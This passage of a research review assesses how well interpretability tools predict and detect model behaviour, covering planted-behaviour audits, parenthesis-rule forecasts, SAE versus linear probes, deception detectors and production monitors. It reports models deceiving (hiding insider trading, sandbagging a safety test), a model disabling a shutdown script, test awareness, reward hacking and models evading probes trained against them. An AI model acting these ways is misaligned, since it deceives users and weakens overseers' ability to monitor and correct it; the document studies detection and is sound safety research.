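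Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested NLAs on further auditing tasks, such as detecting that a model had made something up without saying so. Scores on every task rose early in training, but extended training lowered them on some tasks. Their NLAs that combine several layers and positions did better and might also make the choice of layer less important.

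### Whether planted behaviours resemble learned ones

All these scores come from behaviours added to a finished model, usually by brief training on one subject, which can leave unusually clear traces. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 such models, including some of the Taboo models. Comparing a model's activations before and after the extra training was often enough to reveal the subject of that training. Cywiński and colleagues had the same problem. In an early draft, their internal methods were unrealistically good at finding the Taboo word, and the advantage shrank when they mixed ten times as much unrelated conversation into the training.

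Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, measured how much the training method used to plant a behaviour affects interpretability tools' success. They planted three harmless quirks, such as bringing up submarines in any military discussion, in two small models using seven training methods. Within each family, they adjusted the training until the versions showed the quirk about equally often. The success rates of activation oracles, the logit lens and two other tools still varied widely between versions, and the ranking of the training methods changed with the quirk and the tool. The most realistic method, which worked the quirk into one of the model's original training stages, often produced the models that were hardest to interpret. SAEs gave so little valid signal that Szablewski and colleagues left them out of the main results.

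If planted behaviours are easier to find than natural ones, a tool that finds them may still do worse in practice. Failing to find them would also be stronger evidence that a tool is weak, which supports Zhong and colleagues' argument that failing an easy test is informative.

However, their test may not have been easy for every tool. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) found that Pando's training had damaged the models. In a sample of 80, conversational quality had dropped to 86% of the original model's, and a judge could often tell their written reasoning from the original's. Wang and colleagues planted the same rules again with a gentler method, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers and repaired much of the damage. They then reran nine tools. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general knowledge and conversation had recovered most,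 so Pando may have been unfair to it. The link they report doesn't extend to SAEs or circuit tracing, so it gives no particular reason to discount those tools' failures.

The reference class should therefore specify the training recipe. AuditBench found that a tool's success rate on models trained with documents is a poor guide to its success rate on models trained with demonstrations. Nobody knows which recipe most closely resembles how a model acquires unwanted behaviour in ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing on models trained with many different recipes, which at least shows how much a tool's success depends on the recipe.

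Researchers don't know the cause of a natural behaviour in advance, but studying one can still show that a tool is wrong. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian or another language to a prompt entirely in English. NLA descriptions indicated that, well before it replied, the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues inferred that some training examples might pair a translated prompt with an untranslated reply, and they later found such examples. This confirmed a specific prediction about something nobody had planted, but they don't say how many other hypotheses from NLAs were not confirmed.

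## Forecasting behaviour on inputs unlike those studied

In most tests on planted behaviours, investigators made predictions about inputs much like the ones they had already seen. A model in ordinary use also receives out-of-distribution inputs, which resemble neither its training data nor the inputs used in the study that explained it. An explanation can be accurate on familiar inputs and fail on out-of-distribution ones. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023), researchers trained small networks on strings of nested brackets and built simplified versions that were easier to interpret. The simplified versions matched the originals fairly well on familiar kinds of string but less well on new ones, and one of them failed on some new strings that the original handled correctly.

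### Two rules that fit the same strings

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tested whether a model's internals on familiar inputs can be used to predict its behaviour on unfamiliar ones. They trained 270 small transformers, the type of network used in language models, to label strings of parentheses true or false. Two rules give the right label for every training string. Under the counting rule, a string is true if it has as many opening as closing parentheses. The nesting rule also requires that the closing parentheses never outnumber the opening ones at any point, reading from the left. Both rules label "(())" true and "(()" false. The researchers excluded strings on which the rules disagree, such as "())(", from the training data and tested the models on 1,000 of them.

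Every model was at least 99% accurate on familiar strings, so ordinary test scores couldn't show which rule it had learned. On the new strings, 66 models followed the counting rule perfectly and 28 followed the nesting rule at least 90% of the time. Another 18 used a shortcut that nobody had built into the data, answering "true" whenever the first symbol was an opening parenthesis. Most of the others fell in between.

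To forecast which rule a model would follow, Li and colleagues looked at its attention heads at the end of the string, where the model gives its answer. They called a position a violation if closing parentheses outnumber opening ones at that point, as they do at the third symbol of "())(". A head tracked violations on a string if some cut-off in attention separated the violations from all other positions. They called a head hierarchical if it did this on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both kinds of position. They expected a model with such a head to follow the nesting rule.

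Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head labelled most of the new strings by the nesting rule. About a third of the models that labelled strings this way had no such head, so the forecast missed them.

The team repeated the exercise with 79 transformers that turn English statements into questions. Moving the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary turns "My dog does like the ravens that do dance" into the same question, "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" The rules give different results for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", where moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" The researchers looked for heads that consistently attend to the main clause's auxiliary and found them in 59 models. Of those models, 76% mostly followed the main-clause rule. Some models without such a head also mostly followed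 it.

That 76% is less impressive when compared with a baseline. The reported figures imply that about 53 of the 79 models followed the main-clause rule, so predicting that rule every time would be correct for 67% of them. Predictions based on the heads are correct for about 57 models, or 72%, which is a skill score of only 0.15.

### What the training settings already reveal

For the parentheses models, Li and colleagues compared their forecast with one based only on the training settings, which were the number of layers, the number of heads and the strength of weight decay (a penalty on large weights). They also trained a classifier on 15 general statistics about attention that don't involve nesting, such as how much attention falls near the end of the string.

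The researchers scored each forecast by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen nesting model above a randomly chosen model of another kind. Random guessing gives 0.5. In one version of the test, the held-out models were trained in the same ways as the others. In a harder version, they held out every model with a particular depth and weight decay.

| Forecast based on | Unseen models, known settings | Unseen settings |
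|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The training settings are therefore a better basis for prediction than the heads if the forecaster knows how similar models turned out. When the settings are new, they are almost no use, but the heads are still somewhat useful. The scores on the harder test are averages over only six combinations of settings, because no others produced both kinds of model.

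The heads contain information that the settings lack. Wherever models with the same settings behaved differently, the typical model without a hierarchical head scored no higher on nesting than the bottom quarter of the models with one. But the general statistics predicted behaviour at least as well as the heads did, so the idea of tracking violations made the forecast easier to understand but no more accurate.

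Li and colleagues don't report that they defined a hierarchical head before they knew how the models treated the new strings. If they refined the definition while looking at the results, some of its success is accommodation rather than prediction, even on the models they left out of the fitting.

### Heads that work against the rule they predict

The obvious explanation for the successful forecasts is that hierarchical heads carry out the nesting rule. Li and colleagues tested this explanation by ablation, which means disabling part of a model and measuring the effect. They made every head spread its attention evenly over all earlier tokens, which erased any tracking of violations, and then ran the new strings through the model again.

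Some hierarchical heads always attend more to violations. Models with these heads followed the nesting rule less closely after the ablation, as expected. A more common type, the sign-matching head, attends more to violations only when the string ends on one, and attends more to the other positions when it doesn't. Models with sign-matching heads followed the nesting rule more closely after the ablation, so their attention patterns had been suppressing it. Yet either type was about equally good evidence that a model followed the rule.

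For that comparison, Li and colleagues sorted heads by their behaviour on the new strings. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings switched to favouring violations on new ones. When the researchers instead sorted heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, as forecasting requires, ablating either type tended to weaken nesting. A pattern that goes with a behaviour can still suppress it, but the researchers identified the clear examples from the new data. In the English models, ablating the relevant heads changed behaviour by less than one percentage point on average. Li and colleagues call the suppression "a proof of existence" rather than a general result.

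A pattern can predict a behaviour without causing it if training tends to produce both. Li and colleagues compare this to red hair, which is genetically linked to tolerance of painkillers, though dyeing the hair wouldn't change the tolerance.

The record of these forecasts therefore supports the claim that models with hierarchical heads usually follow the nesting rule, which is enough for someone choosing between models. It doesn't show that the heads implement the rule. An engineer who believed they did and flattened the sign-matching heads to remove nesting would probably increase it.

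Ablation isn't a dependable guide to new inputs either. Flattening attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and the effects on familiar and new strings correlated at 0.24. The correlation may be low partly because nearly all the effects on familiar strings were tiny, leaving little variation to correlate. Li and colleagues suspect that models contain backup circuits that make up for the damage on familiar strings but not on new ones. If so, an ablation that does nothing on familiar inputs is weak evidence that the disabled part is unimportant. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) describes a similar case in a language model, where disabling one unit changed predictions by less than 0.001 nats because many other units carried the same feature.

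Probing a model for information and testing whether the model uses that information can also give opposite results. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the final layer, a probe could read the count from the tokens that represent the objects, but replacing those tokens' activations did not affect the answer. In the middle layers, replacing them changed the answer, but the probe could recover little about the count.

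### Predicting a language model's mistakes

Causal role mattered more in a study that predicted which answers a model would get wrong. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. The model had to pick out the name that a sentence doesn't repeat, decide whether a price falls within a range, name the country a city is in, answer multiple-choice questions, and follow an instruction to reveal nothing about Harry Potter. The researchers then changed each task in two ways that should not change the right answer but made the model less accurate.

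Their best method, counterfactual simulation, depends on knowing roughly how the model does the task. For the countries, they search familiar prompts for a small part of the activations that holds the country. They want a part such that copying it from a prompt about Lima into a prompt about Oslo changes the answer from Norway to Peru. Given a new prompt, they copy that part into *k* familiar prompts that the model gets right, and calculate

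score = (copies that produce the model's answer to the new prompt) / *k*

A high score suggests that the model reached its answer by the usual route, so the method predicts that the answer is correct.

The table compares this with two alternatives. One is the model's confidence, measured as the probability it gave to the words of its answer. The other is a probe on the prompt's last token, trained on familiar examples of right and wrong answers. The scores are again AUROC, here the probability of ranking a correct answer above a wrong one. The confidence column shows the best of four versions for each row, which favours confidence in the comparison.

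| Change to the task | Confidence | Probe on last token | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices in another currency | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Chinese names | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.997 |
| Example cities all from Suriname | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| A false hint among the multiple-choice options | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Longer Harry Potter passages | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method for eight of the ten changes, and Huang and colleagues put its average advantage over earlier methods at 13.84%. The advantage was largest where the model was least accurate. When the two example cities in the prompt came from Vietnam, the model's accuracy fell only from 90% to 89%, and confidence and simulation both scored 0.93. When the cities came from Suriname, accuracy fell to 72%, and confidence scored 0.74 while simulation still scored 0.93.

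Simulation and the probe differ in both their procedure and the activations they use, so Huang and colleagues also trained the same kind of probe on the causal part. With Chinese names, this probe scored 0.81, compared with 0.61 for the one on the last token. But when they reworded the question about names, the probe on the causal part scored 0.67, lower than the 0.75 scored by a probe on activations outside the mechanism.

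A feature can causally affect a model's behaviour without being useful for predicting it. Some activations in early layers strongly affected the answer but predicted poorly whether it would be right. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model computes them easily even when it goes on to make a mistake.

These findings are compatible with those of Li and colleagues because the two teams predicted different things. Li's team compared many models, and a side effect of training can be a good sign of which rule a model learned. Huang's team compared inputs to a single model. In that setting, a probe may rely on incidental signs of a wrong answer that disappear when the wording changes, whereas an error in something the model uses to produce its answer is likely to matter in any wording.

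Huang's method also needs more information, including the model's activations and its answer on the new input. It can therefore flag a suspect answer but can't warn anyone before the model has met that kind of input. It also depends on a mechanism that earlier research has worked out. Huang and colleagues found no clear advantage over confidence on the multiple-choice questions, which cover subjects from law to algebra and share little except their format.

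### Ranking image classifiers

Forecasts about whole models have also worked on larger networks. Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, studied 48 ways of building and training an image classifier. They trained each on three styles of picture, such as photographs, paintings and cartoons, and tested it on a fourth, such as sketches. Using only the training styles, they extracted a circuit for each class of object in each style and calculated

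score = average similarity of same-class circuits − average similarity of different-class circuits

A high score means that the network recognises dogs in much the same way in photographs and paintings, but recognises horses differently. The ranking by this score correlated at 0.88 with the ranking by accuracy on the fourth style. Ranking by ordinary accuracy on the training styles gave a correlation of 0.73, so the circuits improved on an already good baseline. With only one training style, the correlation fell to about 0.4 or 0.5.

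Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, made similar forecasts without tracing any mechanism. They compare this to using cholesterol to warn of heart disease before anyone understood the biology. Their markers describe the shape of the cloud of activations that each class of image produces. Among the networks they trained themselves, those whose clouds had fewer effective dimensions tended to perform worse on new classes.

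They then applied this finding to 20 public architectures, each available with an older and a newer set of weights. The newer weights are more accurate on ImageNet, the standard collection of images that both sets were trained on. But in architectures where the older weights scored higher on the markers, the older weights did better on new data. This is good evidence for the markers, because a prediction based on ImageNet accuracy would have been that the newer weights do better.

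### A string that distracts a line counter

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) used a mechanism they found in Claude 3.5 Haiku to design an input that should make the model fail. Text with a fixed line width starts a new line before any word that would cross the margin. The model predicts these line breaks well, although it receives only tokens. Starting from an attribution graph, the researchers worked out that it counts the characters in the current line, compares the count with the length of earlier lines, and checks whether the next word will fit. The attention heads that count characters attend to the previous line break.

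The team then examined the same heads on other kinds of text. In git diffs, which list changes to code, the heads attended to the marker "@@" instead. This suggested that "@@" might also draw their attention away in ordinary prose. To test this, the researchers used a prompt in which the next word, "aluminum", was too long for the line. The model gave a line break a probability of 0.79. Inserting "@@" without changing the line's length drew the heads' attention and disrupted this prediction.

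To test how easily a guess could have succeeded, the researchers tried 180 different pairs of characters in the same places. Most had a moderate effect and usually left the line break as the most likely continuation. A few substantially disrupted the line-break prediction, and most of those looked like code. If nine of the 180 did so, a random choice would succeed one time in 20, and by the earlier formula the method's single success would raise the probability that it is reliable from 5% to 51%.

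A random choice is a weak baseline, though, because someone who had never looked inside the model might still guess that code symbols would confuse it. If half of such symbols do, the same success raises the probability only to about 10%. The better evidence for the mechanism is that, across the 180 pairs, the more a pair distracted the counting heads, the more it tended to affect the line break, which someone merely guessing that code symbols cause confusion wouldn't have predicted.

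The "@@" experiment is a fairly severe test of this explanation of line breaks, but it is much weaker evidence of how often attribution graphs lead to correct forecasts. By the calculation used for the auditing games, one success in one try gives an estimated success rate of 67%, with a 95% range from 16% to 99%. Even that estimate assumes the team would have published a failure, and Gurnee and colleagues don't say whether they tried other illusions that didn't work. After finding one head that detects the approaching margin, they also correctly predicted that there must be more, but that prediction was about the model's internals, not its behaviour.

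It is also unclear how much the graph contributed. The team had first made little progress finding the mechanism with probes and interventions alone, so the graph and its features probably helped. But the clue about "@@" came from researchers choosing to look at the heads on a wider range of text. The team also recommends studying tasks that a model performs consistently well, because these are more likely to have clear mechanisms. Success on line breaks is therefore a poor guide to how well the same approach would work on rare or erratic behaviour.

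## Probes and sparse autoencoder features as detectors on new data

Each time a detector runs, it predicts whether a conversation contains some behaviour. One test can score thousands of these predictions, so detectors have the easiest record to count in interpretability. Most detectors are probes on a model's raw activations. Researchers can also build them from sparse autoencoder features, and two teams expected detectors of this kind to generalise better to unfamiliar data.

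### From a score to an alarm

A linear probe's score is a weighted sum of the activations, plus a constant:

score = *w*·*x* + *b*

Researchers usually train a probe with logistic regression, which adjusts *w* and *b* until 1/(1 + e^(−score)) is close to 1 for examples with the property and close to 0 for the rest. A conversation has many tokens, so they also have to decide whether to use the last token, an average across tokens or the highest-scoring token.

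A probe's score becomes a prediction only when someone sets a threshold for raising an alarm. It is sensible to start from the false alarm rate that people can tolerate. For a 1% rate, researchers run the probe on harmless conversations held out of training and set the threshold at the score that only 1% of them exceed. They then measure recall at that threshold. Setting a threshold for a very low false alarm rate requires a lot of harmless conversations. Even with 10,000, the threshold for a 0.1% rate depends on the ten highest scores, and the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.18%.

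Many studies report AUROC instead, which averages over all thresholds, including ones that would flag half of all conversations. The table shows what different AUROC values imply at strict thresholds, assuming the scores of harmless and bad conversations follow bell curves of equal width.

| AUROC | Recall at 1% false alarms | Recall at 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 30% | 10% |
| 0.95 | 50% | 22% |
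| 0.99 | 83% | 58% |
| 0.999 | 98% | 90% |

Suppose a model holds a million conversations a day and deceives the user in 100 of them. A probe with an AUROC of 0.99, set to flag 1% of honest conversations, catches 83 of the deceptive ones and raises about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. If reviewers can read only about 1,000 conversations a day, they have to lower the false positive rate to 0.1%, and the probe then catches 58. Its accuracy rises from 99% to 99.9%, even though it catches less deception.

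### SAE probes on 113 tasks

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE probes with ordinary probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks. Some were simple, such as telling whether an athlete plays basketball, and others were hard, such as telling whether a newspaper ran a headline on its front page. The main experiments used activations from Gemma 2 9B.

To build an SAE probe, the team measured how much each feature's average activity differed between the two classes, kept the 16 or 128 features with the largest differences, and trained a logistic regression on them. If features correspond to real concepts, a probe that uses only a few should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training data. The team expected this to help most when the data were poor. As baselines, it trained five kinds of classifier on the raw activations, including logistic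 regression, nearest neighbours and a small neural network.

With so many SAEs and settings available, some SAE probe would probably score best on any given test by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore imagined a practitioner who has a set of methods, picks the one that scores best on validation data, and only then measures it on the test data. They asked whether adding SAE probes to the set raised the test score. This comparison measures only what SAEs add to existing methods.

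SAE probes did not improve test scores on average. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner would have picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, which slightly lowered the average test score. SAE probes also gave no meaningful advantage when the team cut the training data to as few as two examples, or when it separately varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%. The result was the same when the team flipped up to half of the training labels. In that test, the team compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, because the practitioner's validation labels would have been wrong too.

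For the last comparison, the team changed the inputs of eight tasks, for example by translating them or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. SAE probes often performed worse than logistic regression on the changed inputs. One feature labelled as responding to mentions of living rooms had an AUROC of 0.99 for detecting the phrase "living room" in English sentences. It scored 0.64 on French translations because it did not respond to the French phrase, though anyone who trusted the label would have predicted that the language didn't matter.

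These results seemed to contradict a 2024 report by Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, who had found a slight advantage for SAE probes. Bricken's team had used each feature's highest activity anywhere in the prompt, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. When Kantamneni's team tried Bricken's approach on 60 of their tasks, the share on which SAE probes beat the last-token baseline rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But this compared a detector that uses the whole prompt with one that uses a single token. The team then let the baseline learn how much weight to give each token, and chose between the whole-prompt and last-token versions of each method. The share of tasks on which SAE probes won fell to 8.7%.

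In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels write that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once they had worked hard on a baseline. They also say that they had wanted SAEs to win, which makes the negative result easier to believe, because that preference would, if anything, have tempted them to stop looking for better baselines.

The study is a limited guide to monitoring because it scores probes by AUROC, which doesn't directly show which kind would detect more cases at a strict threshold. The SAE probes might also improve with more work. Kantamneni and colleagues mention another study in which SAE probes that used the full dictionary beat the baselines on safety-related data, though those baselines again used a single token.

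### A failed prediction at DeepMind

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar failure in March 2025. They had invested heavily in SAEs and wanted to know whether SAEs could do anything useful that simpler methods couldn't. They tested SAEs on detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts with jailbreaks, which are text added to get a model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse.

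The test on new data was fairly demanding. The 4,046 training examples used four jailbreaks, while the 3,850 new ones came from other datasets and used two jailbreaks not used in training. Some prompts in both sets only looked harmful. In training, for example, the task might be to count the words in a quoted dangerous request, while in the new data it might be to give synonyms for the key words.

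The team expected ordinary probes to match or beat SAE probes on familiar prompts, and SAE probes to do better on new ones. But the ordinary linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.999 on the new prompts. Probes that used a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. Those with about 20 features were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on new ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

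This is probably because the SAE discarded information that matters mainly on new prompts. When the team trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations instead of the originals, AUROC fell by less than 0.002 on familiar test prompts but by 0.048 on new ones.

SAEs did help find flaws in the data, which the scores don't reflect. An early version of the training data contained questions only among the harmless prompts, and the team noticed because a feature for question marks separated harmful from harmless prompts well. The team then cleaned the data, which presumably helped the linear probe too. Kantamneni and colleagues also found data problems this way. One of their features conflicted with many labels in a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and those labels were often wrong. But logistic regression exposed the same errors, so SAEs were convenient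 but not necessary for finding them.

This failed prediction should still count against SAEs. Smith and colleagues became less sure that even a perfect SAE should have won, because "harmful intent" may not be a combination of a few simple concepts, in which case no small set of features could capture it. That's plausible, but they thought of it after seeing the result, and they had chosen the task because they believed it would suit SAEs.

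They write that "no individual negative result is a strong update", and rely instead on a pattern of such results. Other researchers had found that SAEs did no better than simpler methods at probing, at steering models and at making models forget dangerous knowledge. Suppose that a method good enough to justify the field's investment would beat the baselines on half of the tasks researchers pick for it, and that a mediocre method would beat them on a tenth. One failure is then only 1.8 times as likely if the method is mediocre (0.9 against 0.5), but four independent failures are about 10 times as likely.

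But the failures weren't fully independent. Two members of the DeepMind team, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, also worked on the study of 113 tasks. Both projects relied on the same public collection of SAEs, so a flaw in that collection could have caused both failures. The total also depends on what counts as a success. Smith and colleagues knew of a few tasks on which SAEs had beaten other methods, such as stopping a model from writing regular expressions (a notation for searching text), but considered most of them niche or contrived. On the same assumptions, counting one of those tasks as a success would cut the odds from 10 to 1 to about 2 to 1.

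The team decided to give SAE research a lower priority, while keeping SAEs as one of its tools. It speculated that the field had invested too much in them, and noted how well linear probes had done with little compute. This decision is close to what follows from the reliability reading. The team trusted SAEs less because its prediction had failed and other people's tests had gone much the same way, though it neither had nor claimed proof that SAE features are unreal.

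### Measuring progress on tasks

In December 2025 the same group made this a general policy. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should measure progress on "proxy tasks", concrete problems on today's models that stand in for the problems they ultimately want to solve. The group had spent much of 2024 improving how accurately SAEs reconstruct activations at a given sparsity, but in retrospect they couldn't say what a somewhat lower error meant for anything else. They had learned much more from predictions that could fail, such as the one about harmful intent.

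When Anthropic researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misbehaviour, the rate had dropped to 0%, partly because the model had become better at recognising tests. The rate rose to about 8% when they subtracted a direction for test awareness from the model's activations. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAE features did not beat it despite the effort that had gone into them.

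Proxy tasks can also mislead. Nanda and colleagues warn that a lie detector might do very well on a benchmark by catching only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", but fail on strategic deception. They also allow researchers on exploratory projects to choose the task after having an insight. The test can still be of a real prediction if the researchers report any tasks they tried and dropped.

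Peng, Movva and colleagues offer a reply to all these results in the position paper *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*. They concede that SAEs may be less effective for acting on concepts that researchers already have in mind, but argue that SAEs are especially good at discovering concepts nobody thought to look for. A probe for harmful intent needs labelled examples, so someone must first have thought of that concept, whereas an SAE learns its dictionary without labels.

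DeepMind's team largely agrees, and credits SAEs with showing, for example, that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing. The distinction also fits the existing results well, but those results partly prompted it, so they can't count as a test of it. Discovery needs a separate tally that includes unhelpful discoveries and a baseline for comparison. The evidence from planted behaviours is not encouraging so far, because SAE features gave AuditBench's investigator little help in finding behaviours it had no description of.

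A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* rejected the standard itself, arguing that nobody can foresee how the most important breakthroughs will be useful. The commenter asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin pursuing only plans that would prove useful within ten years. This is a fair objection to funding only short-term work, but it gives no reason to trust a detector that has failed its tests, because a research programme can be valuable while its current tools are unreliable.

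### Probes for deception

Deception is harder to detect than harmful intent because it depends on the model, not just on what the user writes. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B with simple material, such as answers the model gave when instructed to be honest or dishonest. They then tested the probes in more realistic settings, including one where the model hid insider trading from its manager and another where it deliberately did badly on a safety test.

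The probes separated honest from deceptive responses with AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999. At a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat, they detected 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses. Smith and colleagues note that linear probes beat SAE probes in this study too.

The recall is impressive, but it depends on which harmless text the researchers used to set the threshold. They used ordinary chat, which has little in common with a conversation about hiding a trade. By the bell-curve calculation above, a probe with an AUROC of 0.96 would catch only about 56% of deceptive responses if the threshold were set to flag 1% of honest answers in the same kind of scenario. This stricter comparison would matter more for a bank's monitor, because most of the conversations it checked would be honest ones about trading. The researchers conclude that the probes are promising but not yet a robust defence.

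Wider tests support that caution. *Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) contains 72,863 lies and honest responses from four models, in seven datasets that differ in why the model lies and what it lies about. The three detection techniques in the study, which included a probe, systematically missed certain kinds of lie, especially those that can't be identified from the transcript alone. For example, a model may answer "I don't know" because it is concealing a fact or because it never learned it. People most want detectors that use activations for these cases, because a careful reader can catch many of the other lies.

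All of these scores assume that the labels are right. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), Lewis Smith, Bilal Chughtai and Neel Nanda argue that researchers don't yet have enough examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. A false statement isn't enough to show deception, because the model may be mistaken. A model that lies on instruction may be playing a part, and its internal activity may then differ from when it deceives someone for reasons of its own.

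Behaviour that looks like scheming can have an innocent cause. In a DeepMind experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to solve a series of maths problems and sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. Nanda and colleagues read its written reasoning and concluded that it was confused by two instructions it couldn't both follow. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied. If a researcher had labelled those transcripts as scheming in a test set, any detector that correctly classified them as not scheming would have been marked wrong.

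Wrong labels limit how good a detector can appear. Suppose a test set has 1,000 conversations labelled "honest", but the model is in fact deceptive in 20 of them. A perfect detector would flag those 20 and appear to have a false alarm rate of 2%, so no one could use this test set to show that a detector meets a 1% standard. Errors on this scale are realistic. Grammar is much easier to judge than intent, yet a panel of three language models disagreed with a quarter of the grammar labels in a collection of sentences that Kantamneni and colleagues examined.

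### Monitors in use

Companies have started to use such detectors anyway, because they need little extra computation. A probe reuses activations that the model has already computed. Google has added probes to production deployments of Gemini, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). These probes are meant to detect misuse, and the study tested them mainly on requests for help with cyberattacks.

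The main obstacle was again a change in the data, as existing designs that worked on short inputs did badly on long ones. One likely reason is that averaging over thousands of harmless tokens can swamp a few harmful ones, while taking the highest score among thousands of tokens makes a false alarm more likely. New designs helped with length, but the researchers also needed varied training data to handle multi-turn conversations and jailbreaks. A probe's performance on short prompts therefore belongs to a different reference class from its performance in long sessions.

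The study also recommends pairing a probe with a language model that reads and classifies conversations. In the earlier example, the probe flagged about 10,000 of a million conversations, 83 of them deceptive. Suppose a language model then reads only the flagged conversations, clears 99% of the false alarms and keeps 90% of the real ones. Reviewers would get about 175 conversations, of which 75 would be deceptive. The language model would have read 1% of the traffic, and the share of alarms that were real would have risen from under 1% to about 43%. The improvement would be smaller if the probe and the language model tend to make errors on the same conversations.

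Other monitors look for misbehaviour by the model. In September 2026 Goodfire announced probes that detect reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score by exploiting how a task is marked instead of doing it properly. Its researchers report that a clear internal signal accompanies the behaviour and that the probes can detect it in real time and at scale. The most informative test of this claim would measure the probes' recall on kinds of cheating absent from their training examples, since models tend to find new ones.

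Anthropic's interpretability team has also moved towards monitoring. In the update of 3 December 2026, Lindsey explains that the company is worried about relying on what models write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Monitors that use activations become more important if models' written reasoning reveals less.

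Anthropic now runs monitors in production that are based on tools that translate activations into text. Lindsey adds that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Consistent with this caution, natural language autoencoders, one such tool, often include invented details in their descriptions. For now, these monitors are therefore useful mainly alongside other safeguards, which may catch what they miss.

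A detector can also become unreliable if a company uses it in training as well as for monitoring. According to Astral Codex Ten, penalising a model whenever a probe finds a concept can lead the model to store the concept in another form. The model may then behave as before without the probe detecting the concept. A detector's past hit rate therefore applies only as long as nobody has trained the model against it.

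The error rates from Kantamneni, Smith, Goldowsky-Dill and their colleagues all come from test sets, where someone has labelled every case. To judge a monitor in use, an outsider would need its recall at the company's chosen threshold, the number of false alarms per day, and separate figures for long conversations and new kinds of misbehaviour. False alarms are fairly easy to count, because reviewers read the conversations the monitor flags.

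Misses are much harder to count. In the example with the 1% threshold, the probe misses 17 deceptive conversations among some 990,000 that it did not flag. Reviewers would have to read about 58,000 unflagged conversations, on average, to find one. A company can instead deliberately make a model misbehave, mix those conversations in with the rest, and count how many the monitor flags. This gives a good estimate of recall only if real misbehaviour produces similar activations.
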